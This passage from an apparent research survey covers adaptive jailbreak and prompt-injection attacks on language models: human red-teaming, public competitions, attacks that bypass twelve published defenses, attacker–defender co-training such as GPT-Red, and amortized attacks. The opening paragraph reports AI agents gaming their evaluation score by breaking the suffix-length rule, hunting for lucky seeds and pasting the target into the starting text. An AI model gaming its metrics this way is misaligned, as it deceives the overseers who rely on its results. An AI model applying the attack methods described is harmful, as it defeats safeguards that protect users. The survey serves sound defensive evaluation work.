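The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. Late in one run, Claude made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started new searches from the previous best suffix. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but results on new requests did not improve. An agent using GPT-5.5 noticed that it could paste the random target into the starting text. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison and told the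 agent not to use the trick again.

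## Human red-teamers, and the four kinds of attacker compared

Automated attackers improve a score defined in advance. A human red-teamer can also form a theory about why a defender refuses and then test it. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red-teamers to comment on the models they had attacked. One model produced gibberish whenever certain words came up, so a red-teamer asked it harmless questions to identify those words, then started again with invented names for the forbidden ideas. Another model was nearly immune to a word game that had worked on other models, so the red-teamer who relied on it had to find a different approach.

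A person's success rate is a lower bound on exploitability, just as an algorithm's is, as long as the person stays within the threat model. But a person can't repeat the test from the same starting point, and the result depends on who took part, how long they worked, what they were paid for and what they knew about the defense. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can prepare the way for automated, quantitative tests.

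### Paid experts with a time limit

Li and colleagues tested defenses built on Llama 3 8B with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

1. A red-teamer gets up to 30 minutes to jailbreak the defender on one request through a chat window, with no limit on the number of messages.
2. If the defender answers only part of the request, a second red-teamer starts from scratch without seeing the first attempt.
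3. A reviewer checks each claimed success. If the reviewer rejects it, a third red-teamer tries, and a second reviewer checks the result.
4. GPT-4o grades whatever the reviewers accept, and the jailbreak counts only if it agrees.

At least six red-teamers tried to break each defense, and most of them had previously tested three or more leading language models before those models were released. For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, with default settings. In the table, RR is a form of circuit breakers, LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, and DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

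| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of the six | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of requests against CYGNET, a closed model whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. People broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though it had looked stronger in automated tests. This reversal may not be real, because the automated results for CYGNET come from a different study that may have used a different system prompt.

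People beat the algorithms in 2024 partly because they could use several messages. All six automated attacks had to succeed in one message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one. Automated attackers can now use several messages too, and those that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained in 2026 succeeded on up to 91% of HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence that single-message tests missed a large weakness than that people will always beat algorithms.

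Li and colleagues also had red-teamers try to recover biosecurity knowledge from a model that had gone through unlearning, training meant to remove that knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers lifted the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. The red-teamers' success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, but lower than their rate against any of the HarmBench defenses. Li and colleagues suspect that extracting such technical knowledge requires expertise in the subject. If so, a low success rate may only reflect the red-teamers' lack of expertise.

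### A public competition

A competition replaces a few vetted experts with a large, self-selected crowd. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an AI agent would come across while working for a user, for example in an email or a code comment. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user in its final answer. Participants could see the conversation so far and the exact target action, but not the model's real name. They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

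Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and Gemini in all 37. The share of scenarios broken is much closer to a worst-case estimate than the success rate per attempt.

The two measures are also hard to convert into each other. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if people spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of the scenarios would have been broken at least once, but only 35% were. Either the successes clustered in the easier scenarios or people spread their attempts unevenly, and probably both happened.

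The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. In each of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios, one person had written every attack. The largest group worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, a count that includes four from a pilot round. If its author had not entered the competition, several models could have looked safer.

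Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the participants knew more than most real attackers would. But the share of scenarios broken is a lower bound for attackers who know as much as the participants did. The number of successes rose roughly linearly throughout the competition, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks, although many later successes may have reused earlier ideas.

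The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A collection of attacks that broke weak models is therefore a poor test of a strong one. The competition had judged each attack on a single run, and many failed when rerun on the same model they had broken.

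### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is the main study to use gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and people. Its 12 defenses fall into four types:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimization.
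- Training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign fine-tune the model using examples of attacks.
- Filtering. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for hostile text.
- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and flags the input if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs.

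The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. It also succeeded in every case against StruQ. GCG, the gradient search, succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Data Sentinel had originally missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it every time. The model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

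The team tested the other eight on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles office and travel tasks with simulated tools. They used 80 scenarios and ran both the benchmark's fixed attack text and their evolutionary search, which had up to 800 queries per scenario. The figures are the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded:

| Type | Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed text | GPT-5 Mini, search |
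|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Filtering | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

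Meta-SecAlign is itself a model, so it doesn't fit the table. Its developers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates of 5% with the fixed text and 96% with search.

The fixed text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defense. On a static test, the undefended model and all seven defended versions would have received the same perfect score.

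Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. Their Gemini results support this, but Spotlighting reduced the search's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The researchers believe that a bigger search budget would also break GPT-5 Mini in most cases. PIGuard did best among the filters, but it lowered Gemini's score on the agent's ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

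Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, telling the search how the defense worked raised its success rate from 76% to 95%.

The study provides much less evidence about which kind of attacker is best. For each defense, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They used both reinforcement learning and gradient search only against RPO, and both human red-teamers and evolutionary search only against the AgentDojo defenses. They never used reinforcement learning and human red-teamers against the same defense. The benchmarks also differ, so the 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 71% for PIGuard aren't directly comparable. And because the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computation, the results don't show which attacker is most effective for a given amount of computation.

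*Learning to Inject* fills one of these gaps by comparing its own reinforcement-learning attacker with Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search on two models with 4 billion parameters. The two attackers did about equally well, which the researchers attribute partly to how easy such small models are to attack. The test may therefore have been too easy to reveal a difference between them.

Li and colleagues' human red-teamers broke RR, a circuit-breaker defense, on 51.7% of requests, while Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker reached 100% against circuit breakers on the same benchmark. The comparison is loose, because the automated attacker had far more attempts and had access to the method section of the defense's paper. Still, the success rate of people with 30 minutes each is not an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve.

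### People and search on the same scenarios

Nasr and colleagues' competition drew over 500 participants and offered $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know that some challenges had a defense. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

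Human participants and the evolutionary search had 29 targets in common, each a combination of scenario, model and defense. The search succeeded against 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded against each.

Pooling explains much of the difference. Together, the participants had many independent starts on each target, while the search had a single run. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a target, at least one will succeed 99.4% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that the search's results vary a lot between runs and that restarts would probably help. If the search had a 69% chance on every target, four independent runs would break about 99% of them. But some targets may be nearly impossible for it, and restarts would help less with those.

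Comparing the search with individuals gives a much closer result. Three people tried all 29 targets. The best of them broke 75%, about two targets more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. Even this comparison is imperfect because people put different amounts of effort into different targets.

The success rate per submission is an even poorer measure of people's ability. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A filter that blocks hostile text shouldn't make a model easier to attack, so the increase probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often successful participants resubmitted shorter versions. The rate for GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter was 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues report that people defeated every challenge. This may be due to rounding or to the competition's stricter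 rule, which also required the agent to finish the user's own task.

### Replies and later tests

The current text of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) cites Nasr and colleagues and acknowledges that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". It lists successful attacks by gradient, search and reinforcement learning. Human red-teamers also broke the defense, so all four kinds of attacker have succeeded against it.

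Later studies found similar failures in newer models. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker driven by a language model made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model alone to protect the secrets eventually failed. A defense that used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is a strong result against that attacker, but a different kind of attacker might disguise a secret in a way the code doesn't recognize.

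*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that 34% of attacks succeeded against the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at the largest query budget, and 13% succeeded with 150 queries. The researchers had difficulty comparing their attacks with earlier adaptive ones, which lacked reproducible implementations. They also ran a version of their attacker on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini Flash 3.6, with the provider's external defenses switched on, and it succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries to break the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer systems may therefore be considerably harder to attack, although the two studies used different attackers.

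Nasr and colleagues left out of their study systems such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They note, however, that such systems suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for CaMeL and other defenses that control an agent's actions. In this test, the attacker knows the rules the system enforces and can optimize text against the monitor, fake the labels that show where data came from, or persuade a person to approve a harmful action. According to the paper, the outcome of a strong, optimized attack on these defenses is still unknown.

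### Taking the maximum

Each attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, so the highest of several valid results is also a lower bound, and a tighter one. A tester can do better still by taking the maximum separately for each request. If $\hat p_j(x)$ is the success rate that attacker $j$ achieves on request $x$, then over $n$ requests

$$\frac1n\sum_x\max_j\hat p_j(x)\ \ge\ \max_j\frac1n\sum_x\hat p_j(x).$$

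The left-hand side uses the best attacker for each request, as a real adversary with access to all of them would, while the right-hand side uses one attacker for the whole test. In Li and colleagues' test of DERTA, the best automated attack succeeded on 35.0% of requests, but at least one of the six attacks succeeded on 68.3%, because they failed on quite different requests.

On RR, the best automated attack gave an estimate of 5.4%, and adding the other five raised it only to 8.3%. Adding people raised it to at least 51.7%. All six automated attacks were limited to a single message, so more attacks with the same limit could not have found a weakness that only appears in conversation. A new attacker therefore raises the estimate most when it can do something the others can't.

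Some of the increase may come from having more attempts. Li and colleagues did not give the best single attack six times its normal budget, so their figures can't separate the effect of variety from that of extra attempts. Taking the maximum also accumulates the judge's false positives. If the judge wrongly records a success on 2% of requests for each attacker, and these errors are independent, six attackers produce a false success on about 11% of requests. Both Li and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues had people check the successes, which removes most of this problem.

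Human red-teaming costs far more than automated attacks, but a tester who only wants the maximum doesn't need people for every request. If an automated attack already breaks a request reliably, a person can add little to the estimate for that request. The tester can run the cheaper attackers first and pay experts to work on the requests those attackers don't reliably break. These experts should know how the defense works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, since a real attacker may find out.

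## Why the attacker must be new

An attack that succeeds is a real failure of the model, even if the attack is old. A low success rate is harder to interpret, because the defender may have trained the model against the same attacks the tester is using.

### The argument

The case for a fresh attacker has four steps.

1. Developers train the defender on some set of attacks, $T$, and keep the version that resists them best.
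2. Training therefore selects for resistance to $T$, which improves whether or not the defender becomes safer against anything else.
3. A real attacker can use attacks outside $T$ and will look for the ones that still work.
4. The tester therefore needs an attacker that searches after the freeze, when the defender can no longer learn to resist what it finds.

For a request $x$, the best attack is either in $T$ or outside it:

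$$\max_a p(x,a)=\max\Big\{\max_{a\in T}p(x,a),\ \max_{a\notin T}p(x,a)\Big\}.$$

Training lowers the first term directly, but it lowers the second only as far as the defender's resistance generalizes. A tester who reruns the attacks in $T$ measures only the first term.

How far resistance to one set of attacks extends to others has to be measured. Liu and colleagues trained one model purely as a defender against a fixed collection of attacks, and it soon gave almost no harmful answers to them. On the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a static attack set, its failure rate fell only from 99.1% to 69.5%. The training helped against other attacks, but far less than the results on the training attacks would suggest.

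Testing a model on held-out prompts from an old attacker may greatly underestimate how exploitable the model is. Even a thousand new prompts from that attacker measure only how often it succeeds, and the best attack may succeed far more often. In most of machine learning, held-out examples give a fair estimate of a model's average error because they don't depend on the model, but an attacker chooses its examples after seeing how the model responds.

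### Five things that can be new

| New element | Example | What can still hide a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The old attacker writes new attacks | It may keep using strategies the defender has learned to resist |
| Requests | The tester uses harmful goals that were absent from training | The attacks may use the same disguises |
| Weights | A new attacker model trains against the frozen defender | It may settle on the same approach as the old one |
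| Method | Gradient search replaces reinforcement learning | The new method may be weak |
| Judge | A different model counts the successes | Both judges may make the same mistakes |

A test can be new in one of these respects and old in the others. New weights also help much less if the attacker trained against a different model, because the attacker has not adapted to the defender's weaknesses, even though it is unfamiliar to the defender.

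The choice of judge can also affect the measured failure rate. In MAGIC, the co-training method of Wen and colleagues, the classifier Qwen3Guard provided the training reward and also judged most of the final tests. On HarmBench's plain requests, it recorded a failure rate of 25.0% for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 1.9% after MAGIC training. In a separate test on unmodified HarmBench requests, GPT-4o recorded 25.6% and 13.4%. The judges nearly agree on the original model but differ by a factor of seven on the trained one. We would expect this if the defender had partly learned to produce responses that Qwen3Guard accepts. But Self-RedTeam's defender, which was trained with a different classifier, shows a similar gap, with 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o. Safety classifiers may miss some of the same failures that GPT-4o catches, or the two tests may have differed in other settings.

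### How co-training papers test their defenders

In co-training, attacker and defender learn in the same run, so the defender has trained against the final attacker more than against any other. One alternative, cross-play, pairs an attacker with a defender from another run or from a different stage of the same run. The table lists what the main results include in the papers on Self-RedTeam, MAGIC, AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) and AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues).

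| Method | Static sets | New search against the frozen defender | Cross-play | Newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Yes | No | No | No |
| AdvGame | Yes | PAIR, TAP, GCG | Its attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender | No |
| MAGIC | Yes | PAIR, TAP, GCG and others | Between stages of training | No |
| AdvGRPO | Yes | No | No | No |

PAIR, TAP and GCG are new attackers because they search separately for each request after the defender is frozen. The closest equivalent of the Go experiments would be to train a new attacker model by reinforcement learning against the finished defender, but none of the four papers reports doing this.

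Paulus and colleagues provide the most informative comparison. These are success rates on HarmBench requests against three versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed adversarial prompts | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

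AdvGame's attacker does much worse against its own training partner than against Self-RedTeam's defender. PAIR and TAP, which took no part in AdvGame's training, show gaps at least as large, so AdvGame's defender seems to be more robust to readable attacks, not just familiar with its partner's. Its main weakness is to GCG, which writes gibberish and succeeds on a quarter of requests, about as often as against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues say they designed AdvGame's defender for natural-language attacks. Here, changing the method probably revealed more than changing the attacker's weights would have.

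Wen and colleagues ran cross-play between attackers and defenders from different stages of MAGIC's training, on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the success rates stabilized, which they interpret as an equilibrium. But new attacks still worked on Qwen2.5-7B with MAGIC. TAP succeeded on 35.6% of requests, and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack not used in the training, succeeded on 54.7%. X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, succeeded on 85.4%, counting a request as a success if any of ten strategies worked. If the defender were at the safe equilibrium that MAGIC's theory describes, no attack would work. Stable success rates during training show only that this attacker and this defender had stopped improving against each other.

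A new attack can also be too weak to show how exploitable a model is. GCG succeeded on 11.3% of requests against MAGIC's defender, less than the 13.4% that succeeded when sent without an attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained effective attackers against a frozen GPT-4.1. They could have frozen their own co-trained defender and trained new attackers against it too, but they report only static benchmarks for it. The more robust version of the defender failed on 4.7% of HarmBench prompts but on 24.0% of prompts from DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks during co-training may explain the difference.

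### When attacker and defender share weights

Self-RedTeam uses a single set of weights for both attacker and defender, which can weaken the attacker. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker sometimes refused to write a harmful attack. A refusal gives the defender no attack to resist, though they regard this behavior as a safety benefit.

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that sharing weights weakens the attacker in a more general way. Suppose the model writes attack $a$, gives answer $y$ in its role as defender, and earns a defender's reward $r$, which is positive for a safe and useful answer and negative for a harmful one. The attacker's reward is $-r$, so the combined update to the shared weights $\theta$ is the average of

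$$r\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid a)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

If the defender resists, the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the defender's unsafe answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the two updates conflict and the model settles into a compromise that weakens it in both roles.

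The formula alone doesn't prove this, because a separate attacker would also learn to avoid attacks that fail. What sharing adds is that each role's update also changes the other role. If $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the two roles' average rewards, a small defender update with step size $\eta$ changes the attacker's reward by about

$$\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J_A,\nabla_\theta J_D\rangle.$$

The attacker gets worse if this inner product is negative, and the derivation does not determine its sign.

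The experiments provide better evidence. La Malfa and colleagues built Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), which freezes the base model and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each role. They then tested both methods' attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Attacker | Target | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original Qwen2.5 | 18% | 9% |
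| ABS | Original Qwen2.5 | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS defender | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam defender | 17% | 18% |

Attackers with separate weights succeeded against the same original model two to three times as often as attackers with shared weights. This supports the claim that sharing weights produces weaker attackers, although ABS also differs from Self-RedTeam in training only small adapters.

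La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the cross-play results that Self-RedTeam's defender is much more permissive than theirs. That inference is weaker because the last two rows of the table differ in both attacker and defender. The ABS attackers' advantage against the original model is large enough to explain most of the threefold difference.

Neither attacker trained against the other method's finished defender, so these cross-play figures are probably loose lower bounds on how exploitable the defenders are. The ABS attacker succeeded 18% of the time against Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter defender. PAIR succeeded 37.2% of the time against that defender in Paulus and colleagues' test, though the test used different requests and a different judge.

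### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's GPT-Red uses co-training on a far larger scale, with separate models for attack and defense. Wallace and colleagues started the attacker from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models. An attacker facing varied opponents can't rely on one trick and has to find each opponent's weaknesses. To check this, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned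 to tailor them.

GPT-Red tailors its attacks using a tool that queries the defender. It saves a draft attack in a file and sends it to the tool, which runs the defender and returns the result with comments from judges. GPT-Red can then edit the draft or write a program that generates variations. In one example, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers.

Wallace and colleagues tested how much such feedback helps a different attacker, whose weights stayed fixed. With the same number of queries, the attacker succeeded more often when it could build on earlier attempts than when it made independent ones, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. An attacker with fixed weights can therefore still adapt to a new defender to some extent.

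To compare models with human attackers, the researchers recreated scenarios from the public prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5, without access to the defender, did about as well as the human attacks. It did considerably better with access to the tool, and GPT-Red did better still. IT Brief UK reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%.

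The human figure is probably an average over attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person could break. That share was 35% even for the most robust model in the original competition. An attacker that refines its attempts against the target should beat the average human submission, so the comparison is less informative about the best human attackers. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

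GPT-Red can also attack systems unlike those it trained on. OpenAI's office has a vending machine run by an AI agent, and GPT-Red practised on a simulation of it before attacking the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

### GPT-5.6 against its own training partner

In its announcement, OpenAI says that it used the finished GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, and that the new model became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. By the definition used here, GPT-Red is therefore a co-trained attacker for GPT-5.6, even though the two did not learn at the same time. Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways:

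| Test | How the attacks were chosen | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a whole domain, agentic coding | Fixed in advance | Resisted just over 50% to 89% |
| Competition scenarios | GPT-Red queried GPT-5.6 and refined its attacks | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the competition | Fixed in advance | None succeeded, after correction of one judging error |
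| Direct injections with fake reasoning | GPT-Red generated them | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The held-out attacks in the first row are harder than a random sample. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Resisting 50% to 89% of these harder attacks is a substantial result, but up to half of the attempts in some categories were still scored as successful. Some of these may have been miscounted, since Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous tasks and noisy scoring keep any model from reaching 100% on some tests.

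In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red wrote new attacks and adapted them to GPT-5.6 through the query tool, but its weights did not change, and the paper reports no further training against the frozen GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had practised on models up to GPT-5.5, so moving to GPT-5.6 changed two things: the defender had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red had no training against this model. Its success rate may therefore have fallen partly because the target was unfamiliar.

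The obvious next experiment is to freeze GPT-5.6 and resume training GPT-Red against it. If the attack success rate stayed below 4% after substantial training, that would be much stronger evidence that GPT-5.6 is robust. The hardened Go program also looked strong until it faced a separately trained attacker. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers against more robust models, so it may run a similar experiment.

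OpenAI's headline figures come from tests that are even closer to the training data. IT Brief UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable variant, resists 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI also claims six times fewer failures than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these results come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing.

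A different comparison shows much less progress. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results for a benchmark of indirect prompt injections in which the attacker had up to 15 attempts. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

The 20.0% is consistent with OpenAI's result of under 4%, which counts single attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of about 1.5% per attempt would produce a 20% success rate within 15 attempts. The two results conflict on the trend, because each new model did better than the last in OpenAI's exercise, but GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 on this benchmark.

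One explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's kinds of attack specifically. The benchmark might also use scenarios that GPT-5.6's training didn't cover, or attacks that rely on a weakness both models share. Training a new attacker against each model on the same scenarios would help distinguish these possibilities.

### The case for reusing a strong attacker

Wallace and colleagues also tried training an attacker while the defenders stayed fixed. They report that such attackers were stronger mainly against the defender they had trained on, weaker against others, and more likely to collapse onto one kind of attack. They present this as a reason to prefer self-play, which is right if the goal is a general-purpose attacker. A tester looking for a best response wants the narrower attacker, because it only has to beat one frozen defender. They give no data for the comparison, so the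 size of the advantage is unknown.

Training an attacker against a fixed target can produce attacks that no longer match the original request. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, its success rate stayed high, but only about half of its rewritten prompts kept the harmful or benign character of the original request. This can make an attacker appear stronger than it is, so the tester has to check that its attacks still pursue the original request.

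A new attacker can also be weak. Few testers can afford a training run on GPT-Red's scale for every defender, and a small new attacker may find less than a large old one. In AdvGame's results, even the defender's own training partner, given ten tries, did slightly better than fresh runs of PAIR and TAP. Skill at attacking also transfers between targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, which trained against GPT-4.1, still succeeded on 82.0% to 88.5% of HarmBench requests against three models it hadn't trained against. But those models hadn't trained against it either, so these results don't show how well it would do against a defender that had.

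Reusing an attacker also makes it easier to compare successive defenders, because the attacker's skill stays the same. But the comparison becomes unreliable once developers train defenders on that attacker's output, because the attacker's success rate can then fall much faster than the defender's exploitability.

A tester can use both an old attacker and a fresh one and keep the higher success rate on each request, as with any other set of attackers. The fresh attacker can also be trained starting from the old one, which avoids having to teach a model to attack from scratch. But if the defender has already learned to resist the old attacker's usual strategies, almost every early attempt may fail, leaving the new attacker little to learn from. An earlier checkpoint, from before the old attacker settled on those strategies, may then be a better starting point.

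## One trained attacker for all requests, or a separate search for each

GCG, PAIR and TAP usually start a new search for each request, which is called per-request optimization. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning can instead write attacks for many requests, including new ones, without further optimization. Such an attacker is called amortized because the compute used to train it is spread over many requests. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general method as learning to predict the solutions to similar problems, which can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each one.

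### Three maxima

A tester can look for one attack text to use on every request, for a policy $\pi$ that reads each request and writes an attack to suit it, or for the best attack on each request separately. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, set out these three problems for suffixes. In terms of success rates, the best possible results are

$$U=\max_a \mathbb{E}_x[p(x,a)],\qquad A=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_x[p(x,\pi(x))],\qquad R=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_a p(x,a)\big],$$

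where $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the attacker model can represent. They always satisfy $U\le A\le R$:

1. A policy can ignore the request and always write the same text. As long as $\Pi$ includes such policies, the best policy does at least as well as the best single text.
2. On any request, a policy's attack can't beat the best attack on that request. Averaging over requests preserves the inequality.

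Suppose an attack disguised as a novel succeeds 80% of the time on a malware request and 10% on a fraud request, while one disguised as a security audit succeeds 30% of the time on the malware request and 70% on the fraud request. The audit is the better single attack, with an average of 50%. Matching each request to its best disguise raises the average to 75%. A policy that picks the wrong disguise a quarter of the time averages about 61%.

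If $\Pi$ contained every possible function, $A$ would equal $R$. A real attacker's success rate is lower than $R$, and the difference is called the amortization gap. The term comes from *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which studied networks that predict a probability distribution for each data point instead of fitting each distribution separately. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes the gap as the result of moving the maximum outside the expectation, which is the step from $R$ to $A$.

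Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, show that the gap can close completely for some statistical models but not others. A trained attacker can't close the gap with a separate search for each request if the best attack depends on information the attacker isn't given. *Learning to Inject* therefore sensibly gives its prompt-injection attacker both the malicious goal and the user's own task.

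### What the gap consists of

Let $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ be a policy's average success rates on the training requests and on new ones, and let $\hat\pi$ be the trained attacker. If both sets of requests are equally hard, so that $R$ is the same for both, the gap on new requests is

$$\big[R-\max_{\pi\in\Pi}F_{\text{old}}(\pi)\big]+\big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}F_{\text{old}}(\pi)-F_{\text{old}}(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[F_{\text{old}}(\hat\pi)-F_{\text{new}}(\hat\pi)\big].$$

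The terms measure limited model capacity, imperfect training and failure on unseen requests. A larger model reduces the capacity term but may not reduce the total. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly expressive network generalizes worse.

AdvPrompter is a language model that writes readable suffixes, and its training alternates between two steps. In the search step, the model proposes 48 candidates for each next token, and the program scores them using the defender's output probabilities and keeps four promising partial suffixes. In the learning step, the model trains on the finished suffixes, so its proposals improve in the next round.

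The table compares AdvPrompter with AutoDAN, a gradient search that also aims for readable text. The AutoDAN column shows the results of running a separate search for each training request. A "warm start" means AdvPrompter first trained on successful suffixes found against a different model.

| Defender | AutoDAN | AdvPrompter, training requests | AdvPrompter, new requests | New requests, ten tries |
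|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 92.7% | 56.7% | 33.4% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.2% | 69.6% | 54.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.9% | 8.0% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
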